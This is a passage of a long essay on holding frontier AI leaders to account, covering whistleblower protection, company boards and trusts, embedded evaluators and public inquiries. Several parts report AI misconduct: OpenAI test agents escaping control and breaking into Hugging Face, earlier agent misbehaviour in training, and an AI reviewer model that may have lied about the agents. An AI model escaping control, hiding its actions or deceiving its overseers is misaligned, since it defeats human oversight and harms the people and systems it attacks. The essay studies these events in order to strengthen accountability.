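Congress has been considering a wider law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken the law, and the amendment would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring employees to wait for a catastrophe. This standard would clearly help someone who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in.

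Even that law would do little for an employee who knows that her company's stated reason for racing is false. Suppose she has heard her chief executive admit in private that the rival is two years behind and that the company is really racing to raise its share price. That motive is neither illegal nor in itself a specific danger. If the company has told investors something different, she may be able to report it to the SEC as possible fraud, but the law would then protect her for helping shareholders, and the people endangered by the race need the information at least as much.

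### The case for confidentiality

Developers have reasons to want staff to be discreet, since a leaked training method may help a careless rival and a leaked security flaw may help an attacker. California's general whistleblower law makes an exception for trade secrets (Justia, *2021 California Code*, 2021). Federal law allows people to reveal a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so it may not help someone worried about conduct that is dangerous but legal.

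The dismissed researchers give an example of a harmful leak. On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make such systems harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say the article undermined their attempt to persuade several companies to limit the development of models that nobody can monitor. The leaker may have wanted to warn the public, but may have set back people already working on the problem.

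Confidentiality can also make people more candid with one another. A manager who expects to be quoted in a newspaper will be slower to admit that a test went badly and may stop writing things down, just as executives might stop keeping diaries after Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI appealed to trust when it defended the dismissals. The dismissed researchers also appealed to trust, because they believe safety staff need to talk openly with one another and with outside experts.

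These are good arguments for keeping particular facts secret, but they don't support a ban on criticism, because a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing how it trains its models.

### Restrictions a leader could defend openly

Although OpenAI's former staff could have refused to sign, the company had threatened to take something they already owned. That makes their agreement much less voluntary than a promise made in exchange for a bonus. Even a fair bargain between a company and an engineer would not bind everyone else. The people whose lives are at risk lose the engineer's testimony without being asked for their consent or paid for the loss.

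OpenAI's clause is an almost perfect example of a policy that fails Kant's test of publicity, because it worked only while people didn't know about it. If the company had announced, "We take back the pay of former employees who criticise us," everyone would have discounted their silence, and the clause would have stopped protecting OpenAI's reputation. That is presumably why the agreement forbade former employees to mention it. When Vox published the terms, OpenAI did not try to defend them.

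A leader with dirty hands has a further reason to reject such a clause, because she is the one who ought to give up some of what she gained by racing. Under OpenAI's agreement, the people who wanted to object risked forfeiture, while the leaders kept their gains.

A leader could defend other restrictions in open debate. Few people would object to a rule against sharing model weights, training methods or unfixed weaknesses. She could also ask staff to raise concerns inside the company first, if someone outside the chain of command had to answer them by a fixed date. She could require all contact with evaluators to go through named people, if she wrote down beforehand what they may share and let an outsider review any punishment. She would find it much harder to defend a rule against revealing that the company had dropped a safety test, or that its leaders privately thought their rivals were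 far behind, because both facts bear directly on whether the race is necessary.

Even good rules will sometimes stop an employee from giving a warning that people urgently need. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who publicly report breaches of EU law if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public may be in imminent danger. A developer could promise similar protection to employees who warn of dangers that don't involve breaking the law, as the *Right to Warn* signatories asked.

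Without such a promise, an employee who publishes a real secret to prevent a catastrophe may have dirty hands, because she breaks a rule she accepts for the sake of something more important. Walzer compares dirty hands to civil disobedience, which suggests that she might have to accept a penalty. But the company she accused would decide whether to dismiss her, and could dismiss her without saying why, whereas a court sentences someone for civil disobedience after a public hearing.

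## Can bodies that companies set up hold their leaders to account?

An employee who learns that her company is racing for bad reasons needs to tell someone who can do something about it. Courts and regulators can often act only if the company has broken a law. In many cases, the only people with both the facts and the power to intervene belong to a body that the company created, such as a board, a trust or a team of invited evaluators.

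Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) offers four elements for testing such bodies: information, questions, judgment and consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information, even if no consequences follow. They can include a veto or a ruined reputation. Someone other than the body itself may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

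Bovens accepts that people can voluntarily take on an obligation to explain their conduct, for example by arranging an audit. Most of the bodies below began that way. But a company can often drop an obligation it imposed on itself, so it also matters who can replace a body's members, cut off its information or end its funding.

Accountability in this sense comes after leaders have acted, which would be too late if their actions had caused human extinction. But a forum can judge earlier decisions, such as cancelling a safety test, while there is still time to reverse them.

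### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, and its first duty was to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but he returned five days later.

One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his sworn testimony to Musk's lawyers in October 2025, shows how the board got its information. The three independent directors had asked him for a memo, and he wrote 52 pages accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to them in a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just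 find a way to make them disappear".

If Sutskever was right, the directors could not have questioned Altman openly without risking their inquiry. But secrecy left the accusations largely untested. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One section accused Altman of lying to her about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought of sending the model GPT-4 Turbo to a safety board. Sutskever had not asked Kwon and testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the board. He did not say that the accusation was false, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

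Others later supported the main complaint. In video testimony played at the 2026 trial, Murati said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, Bloomberg Law reported. Former directors testified that they had removed him because of doubts about his honesty and candour, and because of his "resistance to board oversight". When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." If the directors were right, Altman controlled much of the information the board used to judge him.

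Altman also had some influence over who sat on the board. In October 2023 Helen Toner, an independent director, published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea. A company can reasonably object when a director publicly favours a competitor, but a chief executive may most want to replace the directors who are most willing to judge him.

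The board was then unable to enforce its judgment. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Murati and Sutskever, the main sources of evidence against Altman, signed the employees' letter demanding that the board resign.

Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the answer at the time was "definitely" no. Her reply makes sense for a body that puts humanity ahead of the company, because a board that can never accept the end of its company cannot credibly tell a leader to stop.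 But the staff would probably have carried on at Microsoft, so destroying OpenAI might have moved the work elsewhere without slowing the race. Competition between developers makes dismissal a weaker penalty, since a rival will usually be glad to hire the leader and the team.

Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A better-prepared board might have interviewed witnesses, chosen a successor and explained itself to the staff before they took sides. The affair shows that the legal power to dismiss a popular chief executive is not enough, but it does not prove that every board would fail.

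The replacement board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct had not required it. OpenAI did not publish the full review. The public learned what Sutskever had told the directors, and how little of it he had checked, largely because Musk sued.

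### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It held about 26% of the new for-profit company and could appoint and remove all the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, had investigated the plan, and OpenAI made several commitments before they agreed not to oppose it:

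- On safety and security, the company's directors would consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He could attend the company's board meetings and receive its information.
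- Within a year, the Foundation would have at least one other director who did not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI would give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Formally, the committee has everything Bovens asks for. If the hypothetical executive cancelled two weeks of tests to beat a rival, the committee could ask her why and stop the release. But it would first have to learn of the cancellation, and an executive who wanted to hide it would not put it on the board's agenda.

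The committee's independence is also limited. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left it that September. When the restructuring took effect, he and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so these directors would often be judging decisions they had already approved. The Foundation's wealth is mostly its company stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. If halting a release cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would have about $13 billion less to give away. A director could sincerely believe the money would save lives and so find it harder to vote for a halt.

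The attorneys general make this arrangement stronger than a purely internal one, because they are outside the company and can go to court if it breaks its commitments. Neither announced a requirement that the committee publish its findings, so the public may not know if the committee objects to something. A published reply to the letter from the three dismissed safety researchers would be a good sign that OpenAI's safety oversight groups can question management.

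### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to avoid the problem of directors who profit from the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which originally let it elect a growing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now elect and remove a majority of the board.

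The Trust has not always used this power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The Trust therefore lacked a majority for at least five months. During that time Amodei, whom it was supposed to oversee, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

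When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave new shareholders little control because they could have pushed the company to go faster. A single share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that selling more stock would not dilute that majority. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders.

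The founders therefore normally choose three directors and the Trust chooses four. However, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one designated seat and let employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The committee can also let employees decide if the Trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If employees backed a candidate who sided with the founders' three directors, the Trust's other three would lose four to three. This is presumably why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

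Daniela Amodei, one of the leaders the Trust oversees, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the Trust's choices. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, which would exclude her, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

Letting employees decide has some merit. They know the company well, the co-founders do not get a vote, and trustees who answered to nobody could also make bad decisions. But employees may own shares, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive when the board removed him and put their share sale at risk. A director who wanted to stop training for a year might struggle to win a vote of employees.

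The Trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. According to loops, Anthropic must give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, so that the Trust has time to respond through its directors. Shortly before the S-1 filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the Trust can appoint. Either document seems unlikely to help a rival build a better model.

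The trustees elect their own successors. In October they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works on global health; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One place was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Trustees may have to dismiss directors, so experience of running institutions is useful, but those who cannot judge a technical safety argument have to rely on experts.

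Trustees who own no shares can still face financial pressure through the company. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock, and that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion. Strategic partners' shares often carry no votes, but those that supply computing power may still have influence because a company can't train large models without it.

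No outsider has seen the Trust overrule Anthropic's leaders. The leaders may rarely do anything it opposes, or it may persuade them in private. When a body like this never explains itself, the public can't tell whether one of these is true or it simply defers to the leaders.

### DeepMind's ethics boards

DeepMind's founders had tried something similar years earlier. They insisted on an ethics board when Google bought their company in 2014, but Google never published a list of the board's members. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, The Economist's magazine, that a confidential agreement would give this board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology if the company ever built it.

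If so, the board had more formal power than any other body discussed here. But employees could hardly raise concerns with members whose names they did not know, and the public could not tell whether the board met. DeepMind also spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. The founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company, and afterwards they depended on Google to honour an arrangement that outsiders couldn't read or enforce.

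DeepMind's health division was more open. In 2016, while it was developing an app for British hospitals, it appointed a panel of unpaid outsiders to review its work. The panel could investigate and publish its own annual reports, and it pressed the division to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Google's parent company. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division, and the panel ended. The reorganisation had removed what the panel was reviewing, so Google did not have to answer the reviewers' criticisms or dismiss them for making trouble.

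### Embedded evaluators

Boards and trusts usually learn about a company from its managers, and the public likewise depends on what the company reports. When Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators in September 2026, one reason he gave was that the company still chooses what its own reports include and omit. He says the evaluators' job is to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

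Anthropic began with METR in October. It gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model test it too late. A model can do harm inside a company long before its release, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone would not reveal a gap in them. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants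 to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is sound. In the invented case, an evaluator who had seen the original six-week plan would notice the same day that the executive had cancelled the last two weeks, and could ask her why before anyone used the model.

According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can remove non-public information from what METR publishes, as it did in the October assessment. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what the missing material means. That is better than having to trust Anthropic, because METR gains much less if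 the company looks safe.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it examines, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest. This closeness is a serious problem, though few people outside that social circle yet have the skills to do METR's work. Governments could reduce the problem by training evaluators elsewhere and rotating them between companies.

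Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Accenture formed a partnership with Anthropic in 2025 to sell services built on Anthropic's models, so it would lose money if a harsh finding damaged Anthropic's reputation. Accenture may still do honest work, as auditors paid by their clients often do, but those auditors also answer to regulators who can punish dishonesty.

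Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is helpful, but government bank supervisors have more power. A bank cannot make them leave, and they can seek orders that force it to change. Anthropic invited its evaluators and can presumably ask them to leave, though doing so after an unfavourable report would look terrible. Supervisors with legal authority may still fail to act. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them.

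Amodei has since proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would make them harder to remove. Some people would go further and have governments employ them.

### Who controls the people who judge?

| Body | Information and questions | Judgment | Consequences | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Relied partly on a secret memo | Gave the public little explanation | Dismissed Altman, who returned in five days | Staff, investors and Microsoft |
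| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Its chair can attend the company's board meetings | No announced duty to publish | Can halt a release | Foundation directors who also run the company's board |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advance notice of some actions | Made in private | Can replace most directors | Founders and employees, acting together |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Unknown | Never published | Control of AGI, by one report | Google |
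| DeepMind's health reviewers | Could investigate | Published yearly | Bad publicity | Google, by reorganising |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Publishes conclusions, with redactions | Bad publicity | Anthropic, by redacting evidence or ending access |

The bodies that can impose the most severe consequences tend to know the least, or at any rate to publish the least, and the bodies that investigate and publish cannot stop anything. METR resembles Bovens's ombudsman, who exposes a problem and leaves others to act, but no parliament has to respond to METR's findings. Anthropic's trustees could take the parliament's role. METR could report to them directly, without redactions, and they could publish a reply within 30 days saying what they had asked the board to do. The trustees would then get the technical advice they may lack, and the public would learn whether they had acted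 on it.

Unlike most other forums, a body inside a company can act before harm occurs. A court would need years to decide whether the invented executive was wrong to cancel her tests, but the OpenAI Foundation's committee could hold the model back that afternoon. An internal body can also examine secrets that would help a rival if they became public. Internal bodies would therefore be worth having even if the law were much stronger.

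The leader can often weaken these bodies by influencing what they know, who belongs to them or how they survive. Sutskever testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at wielding power, and that it would be very hard for a "saint" to get there. If he is right, companies should design these bodies to withstand a leader who wants to escape their oversight. Managers should not be able to remove a member or an evaluator without giving public reasons, and someone outside the company should be able to enforce that rule. The company could pay for several years of the bodies' work in advance through a fund it cannot withdraw from. Members should have a successor and a plan ready before they need to dismiss anyone.

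The leader's influence is also one reason that approval from such a body means less than it seems to. If an executive tells the public that an independent board reviewed her decision to race, people can fairly ask what the board saw, whether it could have said no, and what would have happened to its members if they had. Even a board with good answers could consent to the risk only for itself, since nobody outside the company chose it to consent for them.

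## Could a public inquiry judge decisions defended as necessary?

A board or trust that a company created can judge the company's leaders only as far as those leaders allow. A public inquiry gets its authority from a legislature, a government or the law, so the people it judges have less control over it.

Governments have often defended their actions as necessary, and four cases show how outsiders can test that claim. In 1975 the US Senate appointed a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate intelligence agencies that had plotted to kill foreign leaders and spied on Americans. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the use of force by interrogators from the General Security Service (GSS), the domestic security agency. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, chaired by the retired civil servant Sir John Chilcot, examined the 2003 invasion. In 2014 the Senate's intelligence committee published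 a summary of its study of how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

| Investigation | Powers | Secret papers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church Committee | Could subpoena documents and witnesses | Read CIA and FBI files | 15 months |
| Israel's Supreme Court | Could strike down government directives | Did not hear the secret details, because the petitioners opposed a closed hearing | Five years from the first petition |
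| Iraq Inquiry | Could not compel witnesses or put them on oath | Read government files, including intelligence assessments | Seven years |
| Senate study of the CIA | Could issue subpoenas, but interviewed no CIA officers | Read more than six million pages | Nearly six years |

### Necessity as a defence after the act

*Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), decided by the Supreme Court of Israel, concerned directives that let General Security Service interrogators use "moderate physical pressure" when it was immediately necessary to save life. Israeli criminal law has a necessity defence, which can clear someone who breaks the law to prevent a grave harm. The state argued that this defence also allowed the agency to issue its directives.

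The nine judges disagreed. An interrogator facing criminal charges could still plead necessity, and the Attorney General could decide when not to bring charges, as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Supreme Court* explains. But the court held that the defence does not authorise an agency to adopt an act as a method, because the defence is for a person improvising in an emergency, whereas a directive sets out in advance what people may do. Only Israel's parliament could give interrogators that power. The court also banned methods including violent shaking and forced crouching, according to HaMoked's *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel et al. v. Government of Israel* (1999).

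The head of a frontier developer might face an emergency of this kind if attackers were shutting down hospitals and only an untested model could stop them. She might release it immediately and defend herself later. A plan to race for several years is more like a directive. The comparison is imperfect, because the GSS needed legal authority for what it did, while a company may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. But like the agency, developers have had time to ask for permission.

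The court accepted that a danger could be imminent even if the bomb would not explode for weeks, as long as the explosion was certain and nobody could prevent it any other way. A developer would struggle to show that a rival was certain to cause a catastrophe, or that only racing could prevent it.

People have avoided the distinction between excusing an act and authorising it. According to the Senate's study, CIA lawyers circulated a draft memo in November 2001 that cited the "Israeli example" and suggested officers could argue that torture was necessary to prevent imminent harm when there was no other way to do so. They were preparing this defence before the CIA had begun its interrogation programme, although the Israeli court had refused to let necessity justify a policy made in advance.

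Israel's Supreme Court later gave interrogators more freedom. In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), a detainee who said that interrogators had tortured him challenged both the decision not to prosecute them and the internal rules for consulting senior officials before using such methods. The court rejected both challenges. If an interrogator can consult his superiors beforehand and expect the Attorney General not to charge him afterwards, the defence begins to work like permission. The same could happen with AI if an inquiry accepted every developer's plea of necessity.

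### Testing the plea

The Church Committee tested necessity by comparing dates. Its 1975 report on assassination plots concluded that the Cold War setting explained the plots but did not justify them. Of the leaders it studied, only Fidel Castro had posed a physical threat to the United States, and only during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The CIA had begun plotting against him two years earlier, and policymakers did not propose killing him during the crisis. An AI inquiry could likewise compare when a developer cut its safety work with what its staff believed about their rivals at the time.

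The Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by John Chilcot, asked whether it had been "right and necessary" to invade Iraq in March 2003. In its executive summary, it concluded that the British government had not yet exhausted the diplomatic options, so military action was not a last resort. Weapons inspectors were reporting that Iraq's cooperation was improving, though far from perfect, and France, Germany and Russia thought inspections could continue. The government knew this at the time, so the finding did not depend on the later discovery that Iraq had already dismantled its weapons programmes.

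The inquiry also traced how the British government came to have so few options. Tony Blair, the prime minister, accepted the American timetable for military action at the end of January, and much of the later urgency came from that timetable. By mid-March his determination to stand alongside the United States had left Britain with what the inquiry called a "stark choice" between joining the invasion without the support of most of the Security Council and staying out. A developer that has promised investors a launch date may also find, as the date approaches, that it has no time for more tests, so an inquiry should ask who set the date.

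The CIA had told policymakers that harsh interrogation produced intelligence that saved lives and that the agency could not have obtained any other way. The Senate's staff checked this claim by comparing the 20 examples of success that the CIA had cited most often with the agency's own records. They found every example wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases the CIA already had the information from another source.

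Several Republican members of the committee rejected these conclusions, and so did the CIA. Its director, John Brennan, said that some detainees subjected to the methods had given useful intelligence, but that nobody could know whether the methods were the reason. His objection weakens the CIA's claim of necessity more than it weakens the study, because people who say there was no other way need grounds for believing it, and they had none if nobody can know. Developers who say that the world is safer because they joined the race have the same burden of proof.

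An American AI inquiry could compare the files of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Chilcot could not know for certain what Saddam Hussein was thinking and Church could not compel the Soviet government to hand over records. If each company had sped up because it believed the other was about to release a dangerous model, investigators could check whether either belief was true. They could not do the same for Chinese developers, though they could examine what American executives had known about them.

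### Delay, redaction and few penalties

The Church Committee finished within 15 months, and it published its assassination report even though President Gerald Ford asked it not to. The later investigations took longer and had more trouble publishing. Chilcot's team argued with the government for years over how much it could quote from Blair's notes to President George W. Bush, and then had to let the people it criticised respond. The final report ran to 2.6 million words, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraq war plan 'wholly inadequate,' UK report finds after 7-year inquiry*. By the time British combat forces left in 2009, the year the inquiry began, the war had killed 179 British troops, almost 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqis.

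The Senate committee spent much of 2014 negotiating redactions with the CIA, the agency it had investigated. It published a summary of about 500 pages, but the full study, more than ten times as long, remains secret. During the dispute, CIA officers searched computers the committee's staff were using, and Brennan later apologised.

These investigations had more effect on rules than on individuals. After the Church Committee, President Ford banned political assassination, the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee, and Congress required warrants for much national security surveillance. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, received a $2,000 fine and a suspended sentence in 1977 for failing to testify fully to a different Senate committee about Chile. His lawyer said Helms would wear the conviction like a badge of honour. Congress restricted interrogation methods by law after the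 Senate published its study, but a federal prosecutor had already closed his investigation of detainees' deaths without bringing charges.

The Irish Times reported in 2016 that Chilcot criticised ministers, officials and senior army officers. He did not say whether the invasion was illegal, according to TheJournal.ie's *Tony Blair led the UK into Iraq war*. Business Standard's *Iraq invasion was 'not last resort'* quotes Blair as promising to "take full responsibility for any mistakes without exception or excuse". He still maintained that removing Saddam had been right. No court or parliament then penalised him, and he was knighted in 2022. This is another case of Walzer's missing punisher, because Blair accepted responsibility but nobody had decided what consequences he would face.

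An inquiry may also have to choose between learning what happened from the people involved and punishing them. Congress gave Oliver North immunity to get his testimony about the Iran-Contra affair. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because that testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. An AI inquiry could avoid some of this difficulty by relying on documents, and by making penalties such as forfeited shares part of the terms of a company's licence, so that they don't require a criminal conviction.

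### The Hugging Face investigation

The closest thing to an inquiry into a frontier developer followed an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios, and invited outsiders to investigate.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they were allowed to do. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They took no payment. They agreed on their terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the company had still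 not disclosed some matters.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | An inquiry under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI, which chose the dates | A minister sets the terms |
| Documents | OpenAI supplied them, and the investigators could ask for more | The chair can demand them, and withholding them can be a crime |
| Witnesses | Nine OpenAI researchers, who spoke voluntarily | Anyone in the country with relevant evidence, on oath if necessary |
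| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The minister or chair can restrict it on specified grounds |
| Liability | Outside the scope | The inquiry cannot rule on it |

The investigators had good access in some respects, and few government inquiries get as much material as quickly. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises, but it invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data, and they spent six days there. METR (2026) gives details of more than a thousand transcripts they examined, including the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. They also wrote that OpenAI had made no important redactions to their report beyond those they noted.

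But the investigators examined only the agents, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company planned to prevent a repeat. Nor did they assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, although OpenAI had said publicly that agents had shown related misbehaviour in training since May. An inquiry into a plea of necessity would start with what the investigators left out, asking who knew about the earlier misbehaviour, whether anyone had proposed stopping, and whether competition was a reason for carrying on.

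Unlike Church and Chilcot, the investigators had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. A public inquiry would need its own technical staff and computing power, and ought to check any AI analysis with a model from a different company.

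A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates American air crashes, and thought Congress should require it if companies refused. METR had already urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

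The NTSB is a good model for finding out what went wrong. It can subpoena evidence, and lawyers cannot use its reports in suits for damages, which makes companies less afraid to be candid. But it looks for causes and does not assign blame, so someone else would have to judge whether an executive's reasons for taking the risk were good enough. It may be best to keep the two jobs apart, so that engineers can explain a failure without helping to build a case against their employer.

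### The bills before Congress

In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies will allow. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition asked for government-set safety standards and compulsory independent audits. By early December members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in force.

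- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.
- **The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a licence for each advanced model before its release. Independent organisations would do the testing. Schiff had called in September for a law requiring independent monitors at every company, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).
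- **The FRONTIER Act**, revised by Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, from July, aimed to replace the patchwork of state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would have a stronger position than METR, which works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, because a developer could not ask them to leave. They would also see models that developers do not plan to release. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a licence required only at release would not have covered it. Even a test before internal use might have come too late, since the agents broke out while OpenAI was testing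 them. Evaluators already on site would have had a better chance of noticing the breakout.

The SAFE AI Act also goes furthest in addressing the race itself. It would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require specified levels of human oversight. A developer bound by such a limit could no longer say it had to hurry because another American company would, though it could still cite competition from China.

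All three bills mainly concern what developers may do next. A regulator that blocks a model has not decided whether the company was telling the truth when it said it had to build the model. Congress could investigate that question without a new statute, since the Senate created the Church Committee by resolution. Congress is also willing to question technology executives when a subject angers its members. In the first week of December, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told both chambers he had not known about the diversion of its chips to China. Hashim and colleagues thought subpoenas for Nvidia's board were likely.

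A select committee on the AI race could start with the same powers. It should have a fixed deadline, such as a year, with an interim report after three months. Companies could ask it to withhold details that would help a rival or an attacker, but someone independent of the companies should decide. The committee should also order developers to preserve their forecasts of rivals' progress and any records of cancelled tests or decisions about speed.

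### When the harm cannot be undone

An inquiry, like a penalty, is useless after human extinction, so nobody should rely on inquiries alone. But while the race is still going on, investigators can test a leader's claim that a rival is six months behind.

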